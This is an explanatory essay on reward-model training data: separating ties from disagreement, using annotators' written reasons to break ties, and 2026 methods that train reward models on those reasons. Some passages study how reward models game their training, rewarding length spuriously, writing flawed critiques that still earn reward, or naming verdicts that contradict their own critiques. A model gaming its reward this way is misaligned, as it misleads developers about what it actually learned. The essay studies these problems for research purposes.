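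A developer could object that separating disagreement from ties doesn't matter once a chatbot has to answer. Even if the reward model records disagreement, the chatbot must still write 50 words, 350 words or something in between. If the developer knows nothing about the user and uses only the average reward, recording the spread of rewards doesn't change the answer.

Even then, the spread could help the developer find a response that few people dislike. Suppose the long answer has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and a medium-length answer has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The long answer's tenth percentile is −1.6, compared with 0.5 for the medium answer, so a cautious developer would choose the medium one despite its lower average. Fang and colleagues found that selecting responses by a low percentile produced higher scores from a separate, stronger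 reward model. But that model gives one score per response, so the result doesn't show that more users would be satisfied.

The chatbot also doesn't have to treat every user alike. Personalisation suits lasting differences in taste, such as how much detail people want, which a user can state once. It requires some information about the user, and it doesn't correct factual errors well, since someone who overlooked a mistake still wants a correct answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to a single target.

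When a prompt is underspecified, the chatbot can ask what the user meant or answer several interpretations. Asking takes the user's time, so it makes sense only when the interpretations would lead to very different answers. When people disagree about whether the chatbot should refuse, the developer may need a consistent policy. Zhang and colleagues give the example of refusing whenever any user thinks the chatbot should, which deliberately overrides the majority.

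The developer needs to know which pairs are divided, and why, before choosing among these responses. The same information matters when testing the finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores chatbots' answers. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six others, a chatbot had asked for clarification, and the judge marked it down in five. A developer who had the chatbot refuse or ask for clarification in such cases, and relied on this judge, would conclude that its quality had fallen.

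## The case for breaking ties with annotators' written reasons

An annotator who marks a tie has already read both responses and may have noticed something that favours one of them. If the annotator's written reason mentions it, the developer may be able to recover a preference that the label 0.5 does not record, without paying someone else to judge the pair from scratch.

### Three ways to use a reason

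Suppose an annotator marks the sky pair as a tie and adds a note: "A is more accurate. B is more fun for a child, but I don't know whether the experiment works."

The annotator could judge again after writing the note. Putting the doubt into words shows the annotator what information is missing, so they look up the experiment, learn that milky water does scatter blue light from a torch, and now slightly prefer B.

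Alternatively, a second person or a language model could read the note and infer which response is more likely to be better. The annotator praises A's accuracy and doubts part of B, so A is the more likely choice.

The developer could also check the note against a ranked list of criteria. The guidelines for *HelpSteer2-Preference* put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and the higher criterion decides any trade-off. Both responses do what the parent asked and fun is not a listed criterion, so correctness decides and A wins.

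Now suppose the annotator had written, "Both are right, and a child would follow either." Judging again would probably produce another tie, and a reader would find no reason to prefer either answer. The ranked list could still break the tie, because the same guidelines tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer when everything else is equal.

| Procedure | Note about accuracy, fun and doubt | Note that both are right |
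|---|---|---|
| Annotator judges again | B, slightly | Tie |
| Someone else reads the note | Leans towards A | Tie |
| Ranked list of criteria | A | A, for being shorter |

The procedures disagree about the first note because they use different information and priorities. Judging again brought in a new fact, while the reader had only the note. The ranked list replaced the annotator's weighing of accuracy against fun with the developer's own. Using the list makes labels more consistent and spares annotators a comparison they may find impossible, but the winner then reflects the developer's policy as much as anyone's preference. The rule about shorter answers also trains the reward model to give answers higher scores just for being short, a kind of spurious preference that balanced ties can remove.

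Ranking the criteria doesn't always settle which response is better. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* reports a human check that ranked correctness above length and formatting, yet annotators marked 36.5% of 1,500 comparisons as ties. They could add short notes on ambiguous cases, but the project used the notes only for quality control.

### How much a reason is worth

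A reason adds information only if annotators are more likely to write it when one response is better than when the other is. For a tied pair, the developer can start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

odds that A is better = 1 × P(note | A is better) / P(note | B is better)

If annotators are three times as likely to write a particular note when A is better than when B is better, the note moves the odds from even to 3 to 1 in favor of A. The pair should then get a soft label of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, rather than a definite win for A, and training stops widening the margin once it reaches log 3, or about 1.10. A note that is equally likely in both cases leaves the label at 0.5.

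The ratio is the reader's guess unless it is estimated from data, such as expert judgments of tied pairs. Suppose experts settle 400 tied pairs and find A better in 200 and B better in the other 200. If annotators expressed doubts only about B in 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, the ratio for such notes is 3.

Even 0.75 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that one response is better. Suppose half of all tied pairs are truly equal, and annotators express doubts about B alone in 20% of those pairs, midway between the two rates above. The label should then be 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.625.

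The usefulness of a written reason also depends on how much better one response is than the other. A Bradley-Terry model predicts the probability that A wins a comparison, not the probability that A is better. If the better response wins only 55% of the time, a 0.75 chance that A is better gives A a 0.525 chance of winning (0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45). Reasons are therefore most useful when the annotator lacked a fact that would make the choice easy, and least useful when the responses are nearly equal.

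Two independent notes, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, give combined odds of 9 to 1 and a label of 0.9. If the second annotator read the first one's note before writing, the notes are not independent and the label should be lower.

### Reasons that defend a forced pick

Suppose instead that the form has no tie button. The annotator picks A, and picks on such close pairs are right 60% of the time. The pick alone gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, that A is better, and a label of 0.6. The annotator then writes a reason in favour of A.

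If annotators always defend their picks, this one would have argued for A whether or not A was better. Given the pick, the reason has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the label stays at 0.6. Treating the reason as a second, equally reliable vote would count the pick twice, giving odds of 1.5 × 1.5 and a label of 0.69. Giving the reason a ratio of 3 would make the same mistake and raise the label to 0.82.

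The content of the reason can still help. Suppose that annotators who pick A name a factual error in B 30% of the time when A is better, and 10% of the time when it isn't. A reason that names an error is then three times as likely when A is better, so it raises the label from 0.6 to 0.82. A reason that names no error has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.9, so it lowers the label to 0.54. The average label over all the picks is still 0.6, but the developer now knows which picks to trust more. Someone can also check whether the error is real, which matters because people sometimes defend choices they did not make.

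### What *HelpSteer2-Preference* did with its reasons

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Nvidia collected most of the data these procedures need but did not use it to break ties. Annotators chose among six grades of preference or marked both responses as invalid. Nvidia left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral and make them look harder at small differences.

Nvidia averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair, as it later did for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and did not train reward models on pairs that came out at zero, which were 22% of this dataset. Its full collection included the annotators' written justifications, but Nvidia did not use them to decide which response was better. In such a pair, two annotators might slightly prefer one response and the third the other. If slight preferences are independent and right 60% of the time, that split already gives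 the majority's choice a label of 0.6, so the written reasons would have to improve on 0.6 rather than 0.5.

The collection contains 24,698 justifications, about 2.7 per pair. Nvidia dropped the 7.6% (about 2,000) in which annotators did not explicitly state that one response was better. In some of these, annotators listed each response's strengths and weaknesses without comparing the two. In others, they compared the responses on one quality without naming a winner, or called them equal even though the form did not allow ties.

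Nvidia wanted justifications in a standard format that a program could read, and decided that having a language model rewrite the rest risked adding errors. That makes sense for its purpose, but someone trying to break ties would want the justifications Nvidia left out. When an annotator picks A and writes that A is better, the justification mostly repeats the pick. If the annotator instead writes that the responses are equal, that shows the pick was close to a guess.

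*HelpSteer2-Preference* also provides some evidence that ties can be broken without written reasons. Annotators scored each response separately before comparing them. When the two helpfulness scores were equal, the comparison still produced an overall winner 45.5% of the time. Nvidia takes this to mean that direct comparisons pick up finer differences.

But guessing would produce many winners too. If three annotators each flip a coin to choose between two slight preferences, all three agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. Because Nvidia keeps the three most similar judgements, each of these agreements would produce a winner.

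### Asking for evidence with each judgement

Studies of web search provide better evidence that asking for reasons can improve labels. For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge how relevant 700 web pages were to particular searches. Some workers gave only a rating, while others also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Five workers from each group judged each page on a four-point scale with no neutral option. The researchers compared the ratings with existing expert judgements.

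| Accuracy (relevant or not) | Rating only | Rating and excerpt | Rating and excerpt, with overlap filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% | – |
| Five workers combined | 86% | 92% | 96% |

The improvement from 65% to 80% did not depend on anyone reading the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to find evidence makes workers think more carefully and discourages careless answers. In a longer report, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues checked whether more experienced workers had simply ended up with the excerpt task. In the 43% of the data that had not been lost, they found similar shares of experienced workers under both designs. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 74.7% among workers who had completed fewer than 20 tasks, and from 63% to 78.5% among the rest.

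Experienced workers took only slightly longer when they gave excerpts, at 29 seconds per page compared with 27 without. These workers made up only 8% of the workforce but did about half the judging. Newer workers took longer to get used to the excerpt task. Zaidan and colleagues had earlier found that highlighting all the important supporting phrases in film reviews doubled annotation time. Writing an original comparison of two long chatbot responses could also take much longer than copying a passage.

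The overlap filter assumes that accurate workers tend to choose the same passages. For each page, a program finds the two most similar excerpts and rounds their similarity down to the nearest 10%. It then drops any rating whose excerpt isn't at least that similar to another excerpt. The filter raised the combined accuracy from 92% to 96%, but Kutlu and colleagues report that it reduced accuracy in a 2018 follow-up. It would also be harder to apply to preference data, because annotators can express the same reason in different words and several may share a bad reason, such as length.

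In a third design, later workers saw the first worker's rating and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating. They corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced no new ones, which raised accuracy from 78% to 96%. This matches the combined accuracy of one judge and four reviewers. With only one reviewer, the combined accuracy was 85%.

In a pilot, one worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted in a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer recognised the mistake from the passage and reversed the rating. Another reviewer guessed that the searcher lived in the United States, although the search request did not mention that country, and lowered the rating of an Australian rescue site. A researcher's rating matched the lower one, but a reader may still infer a direction from assumptions that are not in the reason.

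These results support asking for reasons, but they are weaker evidence for using those reasons to break ties. Each page had a correct answer from the expert ratings, and none was a tie. The workers also pasted in excerpts, whereas the annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* wrote free text. Kutlu and colleagues cite a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and colleagues in which free-text justifications alone did not improve accuracy.

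Requiring evidence could discourage honest ties. A single passage can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, and some workers who rated pages irrelevant entered "N/A" as their excerpt. Similarly, an annotator can quote an error in one response but not a passage that proves two responses equally good, so picking a winner may be easier than defending a tie.

### Arguing over disputed labels

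Other projects have workers exchange reasons when their labels conflict. In MicroTalk, a 2016 system by Drapeau and colleagues, workers justify their answer, see another worker's argument for the opposite answer, and can then change their mind. Kutlu and colleagues report that this generally improved accuracy, but that spending the same budget on more labels improved it further.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced MicroTalk's single exchange with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers. In one task, workers decided whether a sentence supported a claim, such as that a person had lived in a certain place. The chats raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for MicroTalk. In a word-association task with many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

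Early trials showed that workers were more persuasive when they referred to the task guidelines, so the researchers reorganised the first task's guidelines into five short rules that were easy to cite. The method combines a second judgment with a check against written criteria. It is also expensive, since workers have to be online together and some must wait for a partner.

Both tasks had correct answers that a good argument could reveal. If two annotators disagree about whether a 50-word or a 350-word answer is better, the discussion may only show who argues better, and an agreed label would hide a lasting difference in taste. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) separates disagreement between judges from ambiguity in the case itself, and uses deliberation for the disagreement.

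A chat might still settle a tie caused by missing knowledge. Someone who has seen the milk experiment could tell the other annotator in one message that it works. But *Cicero* starts a discussion only between workers whose answers conflict, so it would never pair two annotators who both marked a tie. A developer would have to match people by the doubts in their notes.

### What a direct test would need

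No published study appears to directly test written reasons as tie-breakers for reward-model data. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), for example, uses rationales in preference training, but those rationales explain preferences already in the data.

*DMoERM* (2024) comes closer to testing the first procedure. It randomly divided 200 pairs of responses to creative-writing requests into two groups. Three annotators ranked the first group directly. For the second, annotators scored five qualities, including readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. They agreed on the overall preference more often when they had scored the qualities first. But a shared checklist can increase agreement without making the labels more accurate, and the experiment did not examine tied pairs separately.

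*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations from a language model that acted as the annotator. Llama 3.1 70B scored pairs of responses under different instructions, and the researchers trained a smaller model with DPO on the resulting preferences. The trained model averaged 41.47 across five benchmarks when the annotator gave only scores and 41.75 when it also explained them. The average was 41.23 with general guidelines and explanations, and it fell to 40.33 with more detailed guidelines. These results give little support to either explanations or long lists of criteria, but the averages cover all kinds of pairs, so a benefit limited to ties could be too small to see in them.

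A direct test could begin with pairs whose correct label is known. In half of them, one response would contain a small planted error. In the other half, the two responses would be different wordings of the same answer. Annotators would judge them with a tie button and write a short reason, and the researchers would randomly assign the pairs marked as ties to different treatments:

- leaving the pair out
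- recording it as 0.5
- having the annotator judge again without rereading the reason or writing another
- having the annotator judge again after expanding on the reason
- having another person or a model infer a soft label from the reason
- checking the reason against a ranked list
- spending the same money on extra votes.

The study needs a treatment in which annotators take a second look without writing more, because rereading the responses may be enough to find an error. The researchers would count how often annotators in each treatment found the planted errors, and how often they named a winner between equal responses. The researchers would also check whether labels of 0.75 were right three times out of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% in the share of errors found, the study would need about 1,470 flawed pairs per treatment.

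The researchers would then train a reward model on each version of the data and test it on new pairs, including some where the worse response was longer. If a treatment broke many ties by favouring longer answers, its reward model might do well on ordinary test pairs but would do badly on these.

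## Training reward models on the reasons themselves

Using a written reason only to pick a winner reduces it to a single label and discards the rest of its content. For example, "A is more accurate" identifies both the winner and the feature that decided the comparison. A reward model trained on the label alone has to infer that feature from many other pairs, and it may learn to reward length instead. Several methods from 2026 therefore train the reward model on the reason itself. Some use the reason to control which features can affect the reward. Others use it to grade the written comparison that some reward models produce before naming a winner.

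### Turning a reason into a direction

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison is between the arm picking up a large red box and picking up a small blue one, and the annotator prefers the large one. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by rewarding red. It will then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

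ReCouPLe adds a short reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model with fixed weights converts the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which acts as a direction in a space of meanings. The same model converts a description of the task into a second list, θ. Training changes only a separate network, which converts each clip of the robot's behaviour into a third list, φ. The clip's reward is φ·θ, the sum of the products of matching numbers in φ and θ.

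ReCouPLe then splits φ into the part that lies along the reason and everything else:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. For a pair in which the annotator prefers A, let Δ∥ and Δ⊥ be A's lead over B in each part. The strict version of the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ∥) + λ₁Δ⊥² + λ₂ max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥|) − α)

The first term is the usual reward-model loss, applied only to the part of the reward along the reason. The second penalises any difference between the clips in the rest of the reward. The third keeps the reason's share of the reward below a limit α, so that the reward does not collapse into one direction. A looser version replaces the second term with −log σ(Δ∥ − Δ⊥) plus the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The rest of the reward may then differ between the clips, but the reason should account for more of the gap than the rest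 does.

Suppose the space is two-dimensional, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the partly trained network represents size on the first dimension and colour on the second. The clip with the large red box leads by 1 on size and 3 on colour, so Δ∥ is 0.8 and Δ⊥ is 1.8. The total margin of 2.6 gives 93% confidence in the right winner, so ordinary training would change little. But with a large blue box and a small red one, the margin becomes 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and the model scores the wrong box higher. For the original pair, ReCouPLe's first term depends only on the 0.8, which gives 69% confidence, so training keeps strengthening size. The second term is 1.8², or 3.24, and pushes the colour difference towards zero.

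That second term treats the two clips as tied in everything the annotator didn't mention. Tie training needs pairs of equally good responses, but ReCouPLe gets a similar constraint from an ordinary preference and a few words of explanation.

### Tests with swapped colours

Hwang and colleagues tested ReCouPLe on simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In some tasks the larger cube was always red during training, and in others it was always blue. They then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward model still ranked the correct clip higher. One baseline, RFP, received the same reasons but used them only in an extra loss, without splitting the reward.

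| Accuracy after the swap, averaged over tasks | Two tasks, measurements | Four tasks, measurements | Two tasks, images | Four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no reasons | 71.0% | 86.4% | 42.0% | 70.5% |
| RFP | 71.0% | 85.0% | 55.2% | 88.9% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0% | 87.8% | 84.7% | 98.5% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0% | 81.9% | 68.0% | 98.5% |

The strict version did best or joint best in every column, but its lead was only about one point with four tasks and exact measurements of the cubes. The gains were much larger with images. The comparison with RFP suggests that how ReCouPLe uses the reasons matters as well as the information in them. The penalty on unexplained differences seems to be important, since removing it reduced accuracy with measurements from 87.2% to 72.6% on two tasks and from 87.8% to 74.5% on four.

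The network may not measure size along the direction ψ. If red cubes were always larger, the network could satisfy the first term by encoding colour along the "larger" direction. Hwang and colleagues trained ReCouPLe on tasks with opposite colour rules, so colour alone could not explain the same reason in all of them. A developer with only one kind of comparison would not have this protection.

ReCouPLe also helped with a task it was not trained on. After training on three manipulation tasks, the strict version ranked 66.3% of pairs correctly on a fourth, compared with 62.7% for the looser version and 54.7% for Bradley-Terry. The test used only about 100 pairs, so the gap between the two ReCouPLe versions could easily be chance.

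Giving reasons for a quarter of the pairs produced most of the gain. On the task of picking up the larger cube, the strict version reached 78.3% after the colour swap with a quarter of the reasons and 82.0% with all of them. But a program wrote every reason, and the cube tasks were built so that the reason was always true. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reliable reasons.

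For the sky pair, a developer could train the reward model to score A higher on "more accurate", B higher on "more fun", and the two equally overall. ReCouPLe's published losses don't allow this, because the strict version requires the responses to be equal apart from the stated reason, and the looser version requires an overall winner.

### Predicting the reason instead

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used reasons from people. For 350 pairs of simulated off-road drives, a person chose the better drive and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". A small network learned to predict both the choice and the ticks, with the loss

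L = L_pref + 0.2 L_reason + 0.001 L_reg

Here L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss and L_reason is the cross-entropy loss for each possible tick. L_reg penalises large rewards and sudden changes from one moment to the next, and doesn't use the reasons.

They then used each reward model, together with a fixed reward for completing the task, to train a driving policy. Three people compared the resulting drives without knowing which method produced them. The table gives the results with the larger of two weights on the learned reward:

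| Reward model's training | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and regularisation | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons greatly improved the judges' ratings compared with choices alone. Regularisation without reasons did better still, and adding reasons to it brought no further gain in either column. With the smaller weight, the judges' ratings were again close, at 68.3% for regularisation without reasons and 67.2% for the full method, although the full method reached the goal slightly more often (78.3% against 75.0%). With so few pairs, the reasons may have helped mainly by reducing overfitting, which regularisation can do without annotated reasons.

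The network is also less constrained than in ReCouPLe, because its predictions of the reward and the ticks share only their early layers. It can predict "safe clearance" correctly and still base its reward on something else. And it predicts the ticks from the preferred drive alone, even though "shorter path" compares two drives.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique comparing two responses and then names the better one. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning. The model writes several critiques of the same pair, and each gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely. Since there are only two verdicts, a critique that gives the wrong reasons will often still match the label and get the full reward.

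*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model and a human preferred the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution, but for different reasons. The model preferred it for its structure and described both answers as factually correct, while the human preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

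To measure how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques, they compared models' critiques with the human ones in Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data. The critique was flawed for 26.10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.24% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a specialised generative reward model. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

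"Flawed" means that the critique overlaps too little with the human's main points, so a valid reason that the human didn't mention can count as a flaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the measure against 49 critiques they labelled by hand. The measure agreed with 45 of the labels when Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main points. When Gemini was asked directly whether each critique was sound, its answers agreed with only 36. The human critique clearly helps, but with 49 examples the measure's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 98%.

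Their training method, RM-NLHF, rewards the overlap. Precision P is the share of the model's main points that also appear in the human critique, and recall R is the share of the human's main points that the model found. The overlap score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), and the reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict doesn't match the label
- 1 if the verdict matches but F1 is 0.5 or less
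- 1 + λ if the verdict matches and F1 is above 0.5.

If the human made two main points and the model made three, including both of the human's, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, which earns the bonus. Rewarding recall alone failed because the model learned to write very long lists of criticisms. Even with F1, the model eventually began repeating the same point, so the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition.

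Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, a second network called MetaRM predicted the bonus. It learned from the pairs with critiques and kept learning as the reward model's writing changed. In a smaller experiment, giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than training on verdicts alone.

The full method's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% across seven tests of preference judgements, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus. (The paper gives 64.8% for the full method, but that doesn't match its seven individual scores.) The difference was larger between chatbots trained with the two reward models. Four AI judges preferred the RM-NLHF chatbot's answers 52.3% of the time and the other chatbot's 39.4%, with the rest tied.

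### Matching reasons one to one

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, breaks each human critique into separate, specific reasons so that a broad criticism such as "B is less accurate" doesn't match several human points at once. The reward model lists its own reasons, and another language model scores how well each one matches a human reason, from 0 to 1. Each reason can be matched only once. Rationale Consistency is the total score of the best set of matches divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all response pairs.

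One prompt asks for adverts of up to 100 characters each for a game called Tips. The human checklist has four points, including that response A leaves out the game's name and breaks the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked response B, as the annotators did. But o3 found three of the four points, for a score of 75%, while o3-mini praised B's emojis and labels and scored 0%.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 across 1,000 pairs. This score would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which two annotators' reasons match, since people can also prefer the same response for different reasons.

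In training, Wang, Liu and colleagues compute the reward by multiplying a score for the reasons by 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is average precision, which is higher when the reasons that match human ones come first. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model lists five, of which the first, second and fifth match. The share of reasons so far that match is 1 at the first, 1 at the second and 3/5 at the fifth, so the score is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65. If the third, fourth and fifth matched instead, the score would be 0.36. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets a reward of 0, whereas in RM-NLHF it still gets 1.

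| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency on HelpSteer3 pairs | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Consistency on creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, but was only 0.05% when training also rewarded matching reasons. Most of the improvement in consistency did not carry over to creative writing, where a different group of annotators had written the reasons. Even there, rewarding matching reasons as well as verdicts beat training on verdicts alone by 8.5 points.

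Training on the reasons also made verdicts more accurate. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the starting model, accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests small differences in content, was 87.1%, compared with 84.9% for the same model trained on verdicts alone. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult reasoning, it was 82.0%, compared with 75.7%.

### Rubrics for pairs without human critiques

RM-NLHF's MetaRM predicts how good a critique is but not what it left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, instead train a model to write a rubric for each pair, with one to five specific points that a good critique should cover. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If the numbers of these are m, u and e, the critique's score is

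q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

An incorrect point therefore lowers q more than a missing one. With two points matched, one missing and one incorrect, q is 4/7, or 0.57. The reward is 1 + λq if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The rubric writer first trains on 12,000 pairs with human critiques, then on these and another 48,000 pairs that have only labels. On the label-only pairs, its reward is higher when critiques with the right verdict score higher under its rubric than critiques with the wrong one.

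Li and colleagues compared the methods on two language models, using the average over seven tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale Consistency | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this comparison, neither earlier method clearly improved on training with verdicts alone. Rationale Consistency came close even though it could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so there is more reason to doubt that it helps, at least for these models and this amount of data.

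EnGRICH's gain of about three points is more convincing, but human critiques may not explain all of it. A much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the first rubrics from those critiques and marked the examples the second model learned from. When Li and colleagues stopped training the Gemma rubric writer after it had learned from the human critiques, the average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result of training on verdicts alone. The gain therefore depended on the continued training, in which four-fifths of the pairs had only a label to learn from.

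### Treating the written reason as the right one

All the methods that learn from human reasons assume that those reasons correctly explain the judgements. Suppose annotators compare equally accurate answers, pick the longer one each time and write "more accurate". ReCouPLe requires the winner to score higher along the "more accurate" direction, but the answers differ only in length. The network would have to represent length as accuracy, and could then reward long answers wherever accuracy matters. Ordinary training would also reward length, but ReCouPLe would label the preference for length as accuracy and carry it to other tasks that share that reason.

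A generative reward model would learn to write "more accurate" and choose the longer answer, just as the annotators did. Its critiques would overlap perfectly with theirs, but the scores only compare the texts, so they wouldn't show that neither text explains the choice. A good critique also doesn't ensure that the verdict follows from it. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began naming winners that contradicted its own critique.

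An honest reason can also be incomplete. If an annotator prefers a response for its accuracy and its clear layout but mentions only accuracy, the strict version of ReCouPLe trains the reward model to treat the layouts as equally good. In the same case, RM-NLHF lowers a critique's precision score for mentioning layout.

Preparing human critiques for training can remove more of the annotators' reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues merge several annotators' comments into one checklist, discarding conflicting statements and subjective remarks and keeping only specific faults. Under these rules, "B is more fun for a child" would probably disappear from the note on the sky pair, although it is half the reason the annotator couldn't choose. For their creative-writing test, they kept only the 207 of 350 pairs on which annotators agreed. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that critiques from one population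 may not suit another with different preferences.

### What happens to a tied pair

All three methods for training critiques give no credit for the reasons when the verdict doesn't match the label. If the label is a tie and the model can answer only A or B, no verdict matches. Every critique in the group then scores zero, so none is above average and the pair has no effect on training, however good the critiques are.

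When every verdict in a group is wrong, EnGRICH picks one critique at random, shows the model which rubric points the critique missed, and asks for a revision. The revision replaces the original only if its verdict matches the label, which again cannot happen when the label is a tie.

If the annotator had to pick a winner, the tied pair does affect training. Suppose the annotator flips a coin between A and B, and the reward model writes eight critiques. Four choose A and four choose B, with two sound and two flawed critiques on each side. A right verdict earns 1 and a sound critique with a right verdict earns 2. The group's average is 0.75 whichever way the coin falls, and the table shows each critique's reward minus that average:

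| Critique | Coin favours A | Coin favours B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, chooses A | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Flawed, chooses A | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Sound, chooses B | −0.75 | +1.25 | +0.25 |
| Flawed, chooses B | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

When a tied pair is labelled at random, training on that pair encourages flawed critiques that agree with the label and discourages sound ones that disagree. Over many such pairs, the effects of the verdict cancel out, and sound critiques gain half the advantage they would have if both verdicts received the bonus. As with other random labels, the harm is mostly noise, but it becomes systematic if annotators break ties by length, because critiques that favour the longer response then receive a higher reward on average.

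This calculation assumes that a critique's soundness doesn't depend on the coin. But after a forced choice, annotators tend to write reasons for the response they picked. Suppose the annotator picks A in the sky pair and writes only that A is more accurate. Under RM-NLHF, three critiques that all choose A would score as follows:

| Points in the critique | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
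| A is more accurate | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| A is more accurate, B is more fun | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 | yes |
| Both of these, and the experiment may not work | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

The critique that most fully explains why the pair is hard to judge doesn't earn the bonus. Average precision is less strict, because points listed after the matched one don't lower the score, but the critique still has to put the annotator's point first and choose A.

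EnGRICH can go further and search for an argument that supports the coin's choice. If all eight critiques choose B and the coin favours A, EnGRICH starts its revision procedure. The prompt doesn't reveal the label, unlike methods that tell a model the winner and ask for a rationale, but EnGRICH keeps only a revision that chooses A. With λ = 1 and a rubric score of 0.5, that revision gets a reward of 1.5 and the other seven critiques get 0. Relative to the group's average, the revision gets +1.31 and each of the others gets −0.19. On pairs without human critiques, the rubric writer also gets a higher reward for rubrics that favour critiques agreeing with the coin.

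A simple change would let the model learn from tied pairs. Either verdict could earn 0.5, plus the usual bonus for a sound critique. In the group of eight, sound critiques would then earn 1.5 and flawed ones 0.5, half a point above and below the average, whichever response the verdict favored. A developer could also add "tie" as a third verdict, but would have to check that the model doesn't overuse it on difficult pairs.

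The restriction on rewarding critiques with wrong verdicts is partly meant to stop models from gaming the score. When Wang, Wang and colleagues removed it for all pairs, average accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%, but overlap with human critiques stopped improving later in training. Removing it only for ties would be a smaller change, since a tie has no right verdict.

Either change would need human critiques of tied pairs, which datasets such as *HelpSteer2-Preference* leave out. The tests would also need to change. Li and colleagues left out 102 tied items from one of their seven tests and 10 from another, so handling those items better would not have raised a reward model's score.

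## Whether written reasons report what produced the choice

Training a reward model on annotators' reasons works best if those reasons explain their choices. Suppose an annotator who has to pick a winner in the sky pair chooses B and writes, "The experiment will hold a child's attention." That sentence could be a reason in three senses.

An annotator's written reason for choosing B over A could name a cause, something that made the annotator choose B. Researchers can test for a cause by changing it and seeing whether the choice changes. The reason could also name a consideration, something the annotator had in mind and counted in B's favour. Or it could be a justification, which would persuade someone else that B is better, whether or not the annotator thought of it before choosing.

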